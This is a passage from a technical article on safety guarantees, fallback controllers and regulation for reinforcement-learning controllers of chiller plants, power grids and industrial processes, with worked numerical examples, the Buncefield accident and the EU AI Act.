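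The backup also determines how tightly the filter restricts the learned program. If the stored backup raised the cooling by only 0.1 per step, a plant with its cooling at 0.4 would have to be at 43.5°F or below, instead of 44.4°F. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, adds that the filter checks each proposed command by assuming that the backup, rather than the learned program, takes over next. It may therefore reject a command that the learned program would have followed with a safe one.

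### A model that covers everything the plant can do

All these guarantees depend on the bound on d. More generally, Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one whose predicted range of outcomes contains everything the real system can do. That range has to cover both random variation, such as changes in the load, and the engineer's incomplete knowledge of the plant. They write that provably safe reinforcement learning does not apply where no such model exists.

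A conformant model can be much simpler than the plant. The one-line temperature rule ignores pipes, coils and air handlers, but it is conformant if the true temperature never rises faster than the rule allows. The rule may overestimate the rise, which can make the check reject a safe command, but it must never underestimate it, because the check could then accept an unsafe command.

A wide enough bound makes any model conformant, but it may leave no permitted commands. Suppose the cooling of 1.2 comes from two equal chillers. If one can trip, the plant may have only 0.6 of cooling against heating of 1.0, so the safe set is empty. The engineer can keep a spare chiller running, or leave trips out of the model and guarantee the temperature only while both chillers run. Krasowski and colleagues describe a similar compromise for self-driving cars and robots, where designers often exclude unavoidable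 accidents that other road users or people cause.

The model must also account for sensor errors. If the temperature sensor may read up to 0.2°F low, the water could be at 44.7°F when the sensor reads 44.5°F, and the cooling must be at least 0.7 instead of 0.5. The 2°F error that the BCOOLER team found would be larger than the gap between most operating temperatures and the limit.

Plant records alone cannot establish the bound, because they may not include a heatwave with a full building. Physical limits are better evidence. For example, the rated output of the machines in a server hall limits the heat they can produce.

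### Gaussian-process bounds

If no one can supply a certain bound, a statistical one may be available. A Gaussian process is a model that predicts both a value and a standard deviation, which grows where data are sparse. Let g(z) be the plant's true response in situation z, which includes the command, and let μ(z) and σ(z) be the prediction and its standard deviation. Under certain assumptions:

P( |g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β × σ(z) for every z ) ≥ 1 − δ

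With δ at 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that the bounds hold for all states and commands at once. This is much stronger than a separate 99% guarantee for each step. If errors were independent, the separate guarantees for a day of 288 steps would all hold on only about 6% of days. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a simultaneous guarantee of this kind to plan safe experiments.

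The multiplier β depends on the amount of noise and on a bound on the response's RKHS norm. This norm measures how complicated the function is, and is larger when the response changes more sharply. Engineers rarely know such a bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the need for it a severe limitation, and concludes that a well-known family of algorithms for safe tuning cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) still describes the bound as rarely available.

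*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data by generating random functions that fit the observations and assuming that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as theirs. That assumption may not hold for a chiller. If the chiller's response is smooth down to a certain flow and then changes abruptly because the machine trips, a function fitted to records without a trip would be much simpler than the real one.

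The bound can hold even when the controller chooses each command based on earlier results, because the noise assumption allows for this. But the plant's response must stay the same while the data accumulate, and the noise must not be predictable from past data. Scale building up in a condenser violates the first condition. If the inputs do not include outdoor temperature, a hot afternoon violates the second, because it pushes many successive readings in the same direction.

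### Conformal prediction and a changing controller

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the response. The engineer takes a set of past cases that the model did not train on and records how far each reading exceeded its prediction. With n such errors and a permitted miss rate of ε, the margin q is the error in position (n + 1) × (1 − ε) when they are sorted from smallest to largest, rounding the position up. The result is:

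P( reading − prediction ≤ q ) ≥ 1 − ε

For instance, with 99 errors and a miss rate of 5%, q is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.6°F, the program accepts only commands with a predicted temperature of 44.4°F or less. Unlike an ensemble's margin, this margin does not depend on the networks' disagreement being a good measure of their error.

The probability is an average over all situations. If one day in ten is hot, a margin that holds on 98.9% of mild days and 60% of hot days holds on 95% of days overall. An engineer who needs protection in hot weather has to calibrate separately on hot days, and may have few hot days to use.

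The statement also requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), which applies conformal ideas to the control of physical systems, notes that a shift in the data can invalidate the result. In a cooling plant, seasonal changes, varying load and ageing equipment all cause such shifts.

A learned controller causes another shift by using the margin. Suppose the engineer calibrates q while the rule-based controller keeps the water near 44°F. The learned controller then runs the plant near 45°F, at new combinations of load and flow, and tends to choose commands whose temperatures the model underestimates. The model's errors can then be larger than they were during calibration, even though the plant hasn't changed. Recalibrating q changes the commands, and so changes the errors again.

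*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. In its example, a pedestrian walks differently if a car drives more cautiously, so data about the pedestrian's earlier behaviour no longer apply. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes the same sequence in a planning controller. The first data come from a controller with no added margin. Adding the margin changes the controller, and the other vehicles or people respond to the change. The method looks for a margin that remains correct after they respond.

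Another remedy is to change the controller in small steps and allow for the worst shift each step could cause. For example, if an update could change the probability of any outcome by at most 3 percentage points, a margin calibrated to hold 98% of the time would still hold at least 95% of the time after the update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses such a worst-case bound to carry a probabilistic safety guarantee from one controller to the next. The main difficulty is justifying the bound on how much each update can change the probabilities.

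Weighted methods give more importance to past cases that resemble the new controller's behaviour. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the weights are difficult to calculate when there are many variables, which has limited the use of these methods in practice. The paper's own method starts from an existing controller that already meets the safety requirement. Adaptive methods adjust the margin after each miss and work under almost any shift, but they control only the average miss rate over time, so misses can still cluster, for example on one hot afternoon.

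### A proof for a known system

Much recent research tries to enlarge the certified set without giving up the proof. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, June 2026) addresses the weakness of hand-designed backups by training the backup instead.

PS2-RL starts with a small region in which a simple controller can provably keep the plant. A learning program then trains a backup controller to reach that region quickly without breaking a limit. The reward is βᴺ, with β below 1, if the plant arrives safely after N steps, and zero if the attempt fails. With β at 0.99, the reward is about 0.90 for arriving in 10 steps and about 0.61 for arriving in 50.

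At each step, the program simulates the learned backup from the present state to check whether it reaches the small region safely, so no one has to prove that the backup works everywhere. A second learning program then trains for the actual task, with a projection that allows only commands that preserve a working backup.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks whose target paths were designed to leave the safe region. A wheeled vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre while following a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side. A quadrotor drone had to fly a vertical loop that rose above a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 episodes for each trained program. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation and the typical distance from the target path.

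| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Simulated backup that replaces unsafe commands | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Heavy penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
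| Light penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

The difference in performance came from the learned backup. For the drone, it could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed backup. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. In a separate test of the vehicle with a longer planning horizon, the certified set covered about 98% of the largest possible safe set in the slice examined.

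When the projection was removed after training, none of the drone's episodes were safe. When it was added only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking errors were 41 to 45% larger. The safety came from the projection, and training with it taught the program to work within the limits.

The proof assumes that the program has an exact model of how the system responds, with no random disturbance. The simulator used in the tests met that assumption, so the 10,000 safe episodes do not show what would happen if the model were wrong. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and tests on hardware to future work. A chiller plant has changing loads and no exact model, so the theorem in its current form does not apply to it. Training a better backup could still help if the simulation of the backup allowed for the worst-case heating as well as the expected heating.

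### A learned estimate without a proof

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (October 2026), Ju, Peters and Arenz require less knowledge of the system and offer no proof. They train networks to estimate the probability that a four-legged robot will stay upright over a coming period. The training examples come from simulated runs, in which the program labels each moment according to whether the robot fell within that period.

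Five networks make the estimate, and the program gives most weight to the most pessimistic. If a proposed command would reduce the estimated safety too much, the program changes it by:

correction = shortfall × a ÷ (‖a‖² + σ² ÷ λ)

Here a is the estimated effect of each command on safety, σ measures how much the networks disagree, and λ is a fixed number, 1,000 in their settings. The term with σ permits a partial correction when the networks disagree. If ‖a‖² is 0.0001 and σ is 0.3, the program makes up only about 53% of the shortfall. The filter is weakest when the commands seem to have little effect and the networks disagree, although the pessimistic averaging makes it stricter when they disagree. In BCOOLER's filter, disagreement can only make the test stricter.

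The team trained the robot on flat ground and tested it with random pushes on flat and uneven ground. They compared their estimate with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls.

| Measure | Ground | Ju and colleagues | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
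| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before a fall | Flat | 30 steps | 12 steps |
| Average warning before a fall | Uneven | 25 steps | 17 steps |

At 50 steps a second, a 25-step warning gives half a second's notice. Robots with the new filter also stayed upright more often than robots with no filter or with a one-step learned barrier function. But the share of dangers the filter missed more than doubled on ground not included in training, where an operator would need it most.

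The error rates warrant some caution because they conflict with the overall accuracy that Ju and colleagues also report. That accuracy is 62% on flat ground, but error rates of 8.0% and 7.4%, as they define them, would imply at least 92%. They calculated all three figures from the same last five steps, so a difference in the data does not explain the gap.

The paper recommends a horizon of 25 steps as a compromise, since looking 50 steps ahead made the estimate harder to learn and the filter too cautious. However, its list of settings gives 5, so anyone reproducing the work would need to check which value produced the main results.

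Applying this method to a cooling plant raises another problem, because the method learns from failures. Only 20% of each training batch came from safe examples, and the rest came from a store of falls and the moments before them. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage, but a working chiller plant has few recorded failures, and an engineer who wanted more would need a simulator that produces realistic ones.

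### A guarantee relative to the existing controller

Instead of guaranteeing an absolute limit, a designer can guarantee that the learned controller does little worse than the one it replaces. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, give data-centre cooling as an example, since its rule-based controllers have years of evidence behind them. At every step h of every episode, they require:

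Jₕ ≤ (1 + λ) × J†ₕ + h × b

Jₕ is the learned controller's total cost so far, and J†ₕ is the total the trusted controller would have had under the same conditions. In a cooling plant, the cost could measure how far the water is above its limit. Suppose λ is 0.1, b is 0.05, and the trusted controller would have accumulated 10 units after 20 steps. The learned controller may then have accumulated at most 1.1 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 12 units.

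The program never observes J†ₕ, because the trusted controller is not running the plant. Instead, the program calculates a lower bound on J†ₕ from the difference between the two controllers' commands, then limits how far the next command may depart from the trusted one. If the budget for the first step is 0.05 and each degree of difference in a setpoint uses 0.1, the learned program may differ by up to 0.5°F. If it differs by only 0.1°F, it uses 0.01 and carries the remaining 0.04 forward. With another 0.05 for the second step, it may then differ by up to 0.9°F.

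To calculate these amounts, the engineer must know how quickly the cost and the plant's state can change when a command or a reading changes. The trusted controller must also keep a small disturbance from growing without limit. Yang and colleagues argue that engineers can estimate these values from their knowledge of cooling systems. Overestimating the sensitivities preserves the guarantee but reduces the savings. However, a chiller that trips when its flow falls slightly below a threshold has no useful bound on how sharply it responds, so the method suits gradual setpoint changes better than switching equipment.

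In the experiment, the program scheduled computing jobs to reduce carbon emissions without delaying users too much. The method never broke its relative limit, while ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning sometimes did. The experiment did not cover cooling.

A relative guarantee allows the learned controller to repeat the rule-based controller's faults. If the rule-based controller lets the water overheat on the hottest day of the year, the learned one may do so too, by slightly more. The allowance h × b also grows with time. Over a day of 288 steps, b = 0.05 permits 14.4 extra units, and the controller may use many of them in one short period if it has used few before then. A limit on total cost, like a limit on average cost, is therefore unsuitable for equipment that can trip immediately.

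### Voltage control on a power grid

Electricity networks seem a better place for model-based guarantees, because the power-flow equations give the voltage at every point if the engineer knows the lines, the loads and the generation. For a single line with a fixed supply voltage of 1, a common approximation is:

V ≈ 1 − R × P − X × (Q − q)

R and X are the line's resistance and reactance. P is the load's real power, which does useful work, and Q is its reactive power, which flows back and forth between the source and the load. The command q is the reactive power that a solar inverter supplies locally.

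As an invented example, suppose the voltage must stay at 0.95 or above, R and X are both 0.05, P is 0.6 and Q is 0.2. With the inverter supplying nothing, the voltage is 0.96. But if the load can reach 0.7 and the resistance may be 30% higher than recorded, the voltage could fall to about 0.944. To allow for both, q must be at least 0.11. As in the cooling example, bounds on the unknowns turn a sensor limit into a range of commands.

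A change in the network can remove that range. If operators switch the customer to a longer line with R and X of 0.1, q must be at least 0.4 at a load of 0.7. An inverter that can supply only 0.3 cannot hold the voltage, and a controller whose model still describes the old line will not predict the problem.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction between commands and readings in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*. They explain that the grid's nonlinear equations make it hard to keep the grid's next state within limits. They also warn that a controller that satisfies every limit in theory may violate some on a real grid, because the simulation differs from the network and because renewable output and loads are uncertain. Local networks are particularly hard to model. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for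 Voltage Regulation* (2025) notes that many methods depend on knowing how the network is connected, and that estimating the voltage at a customer's meter from local measurements alone remains difficult.

*PowerZooJax* (2026) is a set of simulated grid tasks. In its voltage task, every method, including no control at all, had almost no violations under normal conditions. Differences between the methods appeared under tighter voltage limits or heavier load.

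| Method | Violations per episode, tighter limits | Violations per episode, heavier load |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 8.73 steps | 0.93 steps |
| Fixed voltage rule | 5.97 steps | 0.33 steps |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.91 steps | 0.23 steps |
| Reinforcement learning with a multiplier | 7.94 steps | 0.83 steps |

The version designed to respect the limits did worse than both the version without that design and a fixed rule. It also saved less power under normal conditions, so it may simply have trained less well. None of the controllers eliminated the violations. The tests covered only low voltage. Even when the researchers doubled the solar capacity, the highest voltage never rose above the supply voltage, so the results don't show how the controllers would handle the excess voltage that solar panels can cause.

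In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), the learned controller changes the network's connections, and a language model suggests better actions during training. The monthly violation ratio in the simulated grid was between 0.015 and 0.043 without intervention, and below 0.005 in every month with the method. If the ratio is a share of time, 0.005 is about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month.

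## Fallback control and protection that does not depend on the learned controller

Any of the safeguards described so far can fail. The limits may leave no permitted command, a forecast may be wrong, or a disturbance may exceed the bound a guarantee assumes. The plant therefore needs a fallback controller, and protective equipment that works whichever controller is running.

### Returning control to the rule-based controller

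Luo and colleagues report that control passed automatically from BCOOLER to the fallback controller when a constraint violation exceeded a tolerable amount or when BCOOLER failed to produce a command. The BCOOLER team and Trane could also switch it off by hand, and Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume. It is unclear from the paper whether a person also had to restart it after an automatic handover. Requiring a manual restart would be sensible, because a bug or a conflict between limits usually remains until someone fixes it.

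The list of candidates can be empty because the limits on commands conflict or because the forecasts rule out every candidate. In the first case, the plant may be running well, and the rule-based controller can take over without hurry. In the second, the supply water temperature may be about to exceed its limit, so the rule-based controller should add cooling before it returns to its usual schedule. The program should record which filter removed the last candidate and pass that to the rule-based controller at the handover.

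BCOOLER's other automatic trigger activates only after a reading has passed its limit by some amount, so it can shorten a violation but not prevent one. To prevent violations, an engineer has to set a trigger some distance inside the limit.

When a sensor stops reporting, BCOOLER fills a short gap with an earlier reading, and engineers configure how old that reading may be. The safe age depends on how fast the reading can change. In the hypothetical plant used earlier, an 80-ton cooling shortfall warms the water by about 0.145°F per minute, so a ten-minute-old reading may be almost 1.5°F too low. A gap is more serious in a reading that has a limit, because it also hides any violation of that limit. The rule-based controller may need the same sensor, so the engineer should check how that controller behaves when the sensor fails to report.

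An operator should be able to take control without first proving that something is wrong. The switch for doing this has to work even when the connection to the learned controller has failed, so it belongs in the plant's own control system.

### Google's eight mechanisms

Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms for the data-centre controller that BCOOLER builds on. The mechanisms can be sorted by kind of limit using the definitions of action and observation constraints, though Gamble and Gao did not do so.

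| Mechanism | Action constraints | Observation constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring for violations | Yes, by checking the commands sent | Yes, but only once a reading shows the violation |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation | Yes | Yes, but it limits the violation instead of preventing it |
| Smooth transfer during failover | Yes, by limiting sudden changes in commands | Indirectly, because sudden changes can trip equipment |
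| Two-layer verification of commands | Yes | Only if a layer also predicts readings |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | Indirectly, by keeping limits and commands up to date | Indirectly, by keeping the forecast's inputs up to date |
| Uncertainty estimation | No | Yes, by removing commands with uncertain effects |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Yes, if the rules contain the same limits | Yes, if the rules can keep the readings within their limits |
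| Human override | Yes | Yes, if the operator notices in time |

Uncertainty estimation can prevent a violation before the program sends a command, but only if the estimated uncertainty is large when the forecast is wrong. Most other protection for sensor readings begins after something has gone wrong.

Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state. In a cooling plant it can't mean switching everything off, because the building or the servers keep producing heat.

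### Why a second check can miss a bad forecast

In two-layer verification, the cloud program checks a command against limits that the operators have defined, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. The second check can catch mistakes such as using the wrong site's configuration file, as well as commands that a software fault changed on the way from the cloud.

Suppose the program sends a setpoint of 47°F because it predicts a supply temperature of 44.6°F, but the water will actually reach 46.5°F (illustrative figures). The local system accepts the setpoint because it is within the allowed range. Rerunning the same forecast at the plant would not reveal the error, because it would give 44.6°F again. A different model might predict a different temperature, but if both models use a supply sensor that reads 2°F low, both can be wrong by about the same amount.

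The second layer needs information that the first one does not use. For example, it could compare the measured load with the capacity of the running chillers, or read a separate temperature sensor. These checks can be much cruder than the forecast because their value comes from failing for different reasons than it does.

### Whether fallback can act in time

Fallback protects a limit only if:

detection time + handover time + equipment start time ≤ time until the reading reaches its limit

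Suppose the plant needs up to five minutes to detect a problem, one minute to hand over, and four minutes to start a spare chiller and bring it to full output, for a total of up to ten minutes. Start times vary between machines, so an engineer should measure them on site. The table uses the same 50-cubic-metre loop of well-mixed water as the lost-chiller example, with a limit of 45°F.

| Cooling shortfall | Time available from 43°F | Time available from 44.5°F |
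|---|---|---|
| 400 tons | 2.8 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| 80 tons | 14 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 40 tons | 28 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

The ten-minute fallback works in only two of the six cases. When the water is at 44.5°F, it is too slow even for the 40-ton shortfall. A controller that saves energy by running warmer water therefore leaves the fallback less time to act. The old controller may have recovered from the same fault many times because it usually started from colder water.

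The engineer can work backwards to find the trigger temperature:

trigger = limit − warming rate × total response time

For an 80-ton shortfall, the trigger is 45 − 0.145 × 10, or about 43.5°F. The fallback would then take over so often that the learned controller could save little energy with warmer water. If the plant's own control system checks the temperature every ten seconds and takes over at once, the total time falls to about 4 minutes 10 seconds and the trigger rises to about 44.4°F.

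To withstand the loss of a 400-ton chiller, the plant needs a spare already running, a larger volume of cold water, or a quick way to reduce the load. Faster detection does not help enough, because starting the spare takes longer than the time available even if the loss is detected immediately.

When the rule-based fallback takes over, it inherits the state of the chillers as well as the temperature. If the learned controller has just stopped a chiller, a two-hour limit on switching may prevent the fallback from restarting it. The engineer must either let the fallback override that limit, where the manufacturer allows it, or require the learned controller to keep enough chillers available.

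The fallback's timers can add another delay. Suppose a rule starts another chiller after the water has been too warm for 15 minutes. If the rule-based controller starts counting only when it takes over, it ignores the time the water has already been too warm. Running its timers while the learned controller is in control avoids this delay.

Some effects of the previous controller last much longer than the handover. When Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers each day, they excluded the first two hours after every handover from the comparison so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. Years of good operation under the rules alone do not test the fallback from states that the learned controller produces, including high water temperatures and few running machines, so an engineer should test the fallback from those states too.

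### Smooth transfer and repeated switching

At a handover, the two controllers may have very different settings. If the learned controller has a chiller setpoint of 50°F and the fallback rules set 44°F, an immediate change of 6°F could overload or trip a machine. A smooth transfer starts from the current setpoint and moves in steps. Three steps of 2°F, five minutes apart, would take ten minutes.

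The inactive controller can also build up a large correction. Suppose it adds 0.02°F of correction per step for each degree of error, and the learned controller holds the water 1°F above the rules' target for 240 steps, or 20 hours. When the rules take over, their setpoint will be 4.8°F lower than it otherwise would be. To prevent this, the inactive controller should keep resetting its calculation to match the setpoint currently in use.

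A gradual ten-minute transfer to the fallback controller is harmless after an operator routinely switches off the learned controller, but may be too slow when the water is close to its limit. For that case, the engineer can define a faster emergency transfer that respects only the limits needed to keep equipment from tripping.

The return to learned control needs a separate rule. If the fallback takes over at 44.6°F and returns control as soon as the water is below 44.6°F, a learned controller that tends to run the water at 44.8°F will soon trigger the fallback again. Each cycle may start or stop machines. One remedy is to allow a return only after the water has stayed below 43.8°F for 30 minutes. These figures are invented for illustration.

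This slows the cycle but does not end it, because the learned controller will warm the water again. Requiring a person to switch the controller back on, as Trane had to do, breaks the cycle and gives someone a reason to look for the cause, but savings are lost if nobody is available. A compromise is to let the controller return automatically after a brief data gap, perhaps twice a day, and require a person to switch it back on after anything else.

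False alarms can also wear out operators. If a trigger fires wrongly in 1% of five-minute steps, it produces about 86 false alarms in a 30-day month. If only one real problem occurs in that month, operators will soon expect every alarm to be false. Requiring two consecutive warm readings would remove many false alarms but delay detection by one step.

### Separating protection from control

In the process industries, the international standard IEC 61511 distinguishes protection from the ordinary control system that keeps the process running well. A safety instrumented system provides the protection. It has its own sensor, logic and final device, such as a valve or circuit breaker, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement becomes dangerous. The standard requires enough independence between the two systems that a fault in ordinary control does not disable the protection.

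It also grades protection by reliability. A function at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 fails between one in 100 and one in 1,000 of the times it must act, and a function at SIL 3 fails between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Engineers may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from an ordinary control system. A learned controller's forecast filter and the rule-based fallback controller both count as ordinary control.

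The same principle applies to the interlocks in a typical building's chiller plant, even though the plant is outside the process industries. A flow switch that stops a chiller should have its own contacts and wiring, and the learned controller should not be able to disable the switch or change its threshold.

Independence matters because protective layers that share a cause of failure are more likely to fail together. If two layers each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common sensor, they fail together about once in 900 times.

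Good protection does not make the controller's own behaviour unimportant either:

dangerous events per year = times per year the plant needs the protection × chance that the protection fails

Suppose an interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If it is needed once in 20 years under the old controller, a dangerous event happens on average once in 2,000 years. If it is needed once a year under the learned controller, the average becomes once in 100 years, even though the interlock is unchanged. Engineers should count how often interlocks operate under each controller and treat a rise as a warning, even if the interlocks worked every time.

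### Buncefield

At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, which had no learned controller, a tank overflowed when neither its gauge nor its separate protective switch worked. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' official account of the causes, petrol began flowing into Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. The gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning, so the level on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. None of the tank's three ordinary level alarms sounded, because they relied on the same gauge.

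A separate high-level switch should have sounded another alarm and closed the incoming valves, but it was inoperable because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded almost immediately after someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started a water pump, which probably produced the spark. The disaster injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

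The tank overflowed two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. The supervisors had ample time to stop the flow, but they relied on alarms to know when to act. Later versions of the gauging software could warn when the level reading stayed constant while fuel was flowing in. The same kind of check would reveal a stuck temperature sensor in a chiller plant.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices and failed for different reasons. But the same organisations had to maintain both, and they missed the warnings. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and the operations manager did not know how often it failed. The firm that installed the switch thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering. Staff tested the switch periodically, but the test could leave it disabled. The COMAH Competent Authority explains that the gauge was unreliable and the switch inoperable,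 and that each fault made the depot depend more on the other device.

The screen also had a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

A separate wire and a separate sensor are not enough to establish that an interlock is independent of the learned controller. A test of the interlock should cover everything from the sensor to the valve or breaker, because a button that changes colour on a screen may not operate the equipment. After the test, a technician should confirm that the interlock is back in service.

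The Major Incident Investigation Board, which investigated the Buncefield accident, recommended independent, automatic overflow prevention in its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* adds that the aim was to avoid relying on an operator to hear an alarm and act. The board also favoured sensors designed to fail safely over simple switches, especially sensors certified to SIL 2 or 3. For a learned controller, the concern about relying on an operator is a reason not to count human override as the last layer of protection against a fast failure.

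### Official guidance on AI in plant control

On 3 December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. It covers machine learning in operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Its definition of operational technology includes building management systems, so the advice fits a plant like BCOOLER's.

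Under the recommendations on fallback, operators should be able to return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so, such as a minimum level of performance. They should include AI failures in their safety and incident procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system. They should also record the system's inputs and outputs and give it a separate identity in the logs. An investigator could then distinguish the learned controller's commands from those of an operator or the rule-based controller.

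The guidance also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop". This advice is harder to apply to a controller that sends commands every five minutes, since a person who approves 288 commands a day may stop examining them. Approval also takes work, and Google moved to direct control because its data-centre operators found that carrying out the earlier system's recommendations took too much effort.

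CISA and its partners allow for more selective human involvement, where a person must intervene when a safety threshold or a change of state requires it. In a chiller plant, the program could make small setpoint changes on its own but need approval to stop the last spare chiller. The agencies warn that problems under active AI control can escalate before operators notice them, so fast protection still has to be automatic.

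The agencies also recommend sending data out of the plant without giving outside systems permanent access to the plant. This suits a program that only gives advice, but a cloud controller must send commands into the plant. The engineer can limit that connection to the agreed setpoints, with no access to interlock settings. Staff also need practice running the plant without AI, because the agencies expect manual skills to fade when people rely on automation.

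### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller for a power grid or a critical data centre could therefore count as high-risk. The list does not include cooling for an ordinary office building.

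The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed both the definition of a safety component and the dates. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

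BCOOLER's purpose was to save energy, which suggests the exclusion would apply. But a similar controller could fall within the rules if its failure might deprive people of essential heating or electricity. Working interlocks would strengthen the argument that a failure is not dangerous, but the regulation does not automatically exempt systems that have them. It is less clear how the rules treat a failure that would destroy servers without hurting anyone, because the general definition mentions property but the exception for dangerous optimisation systems mentions only health and safety.

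The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, two months before that change. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft covers systems that directly protect infrastructure and excludes functions that only inform or optimise. On its help site for the Act, the Commission gives AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres as an example of a high-risk system.

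| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Measures to support staff knowledge of AI, for all providers and organisations using AI systems; the 2026 regulation reworded this duty |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use or on the market |

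As of December 2026, the high-risk duties for critical infrastructure are therefore still a year away. Other systems already on the market or in service by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The provision does not mention retraining, so it is uncertain how it would apply to a controller retrained daily, as BCOOLER was.

Five of the Act's articles bear most directly on a high-risk plant controller:

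- Article 9 requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life. For a plant controller, the risks should include a handover that fails or comes too late.
- Article 12 requires automatic logging, which should cover commands, forecasts and handovers.
- Article 14 requires human oversight, including a way to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.
- Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and requires systems that keep learning to limit harmful feedback from their own outputs.
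- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months.

For a cooling plant, the stop control in Article 14 should stop the learned program and start the rule-based controller, so that the plant does not stay on its last setpoints. Operators should test the stop control on the working plant.

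## Trials on real plants and what their records show

A learned controller usually takes over a working plant in stages, so that engineers can find its mistakes while people or existing controls still run most of the equipment. The table lists the stages in a common order, with the evidence an engineer should have before moving to the next stage and the faults that can remain.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence for moving on | Faults that can remain |
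|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The program runs on recorded data, and nobody carries out its commands | Every command obeys its limits, and predictions respond correctly when one command changes | Wrong predictions for commands the old controller never used |
| Simulation | The program controls a model of the plant | Readings stay within limits through hot days, equipment trips and sensor faults | Anything the model gets wrong |
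| Advice | Operators decide whether to carry out each recommendation | Operators accept nearly all of them, engineers can explain the rest, and readings match predictions | Mistakes that operators corrected without recording them |
| Limited control | The program commands part of the plant, or uses a narrow range | Violations are no more frequent or severe than under the old controller, and the fallback works when tested | Problems that appear only when the program commands everything |
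| Wider control | The program commands the whole plant over its full range | Monitoring continues, and engineers repeat the earlier tests after each change to the model or the plant | Rare faults and extreme weather |

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went through these stages with one distillation column. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from liquids with similar boiling points. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Changes in the weather often upset the balance, and conventional automatic control had not solved the problem.

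The control-systems supplier Yokogawa developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. This program sets the valve openings directly, whereas BCOOLER sends setpoints to local control loops.

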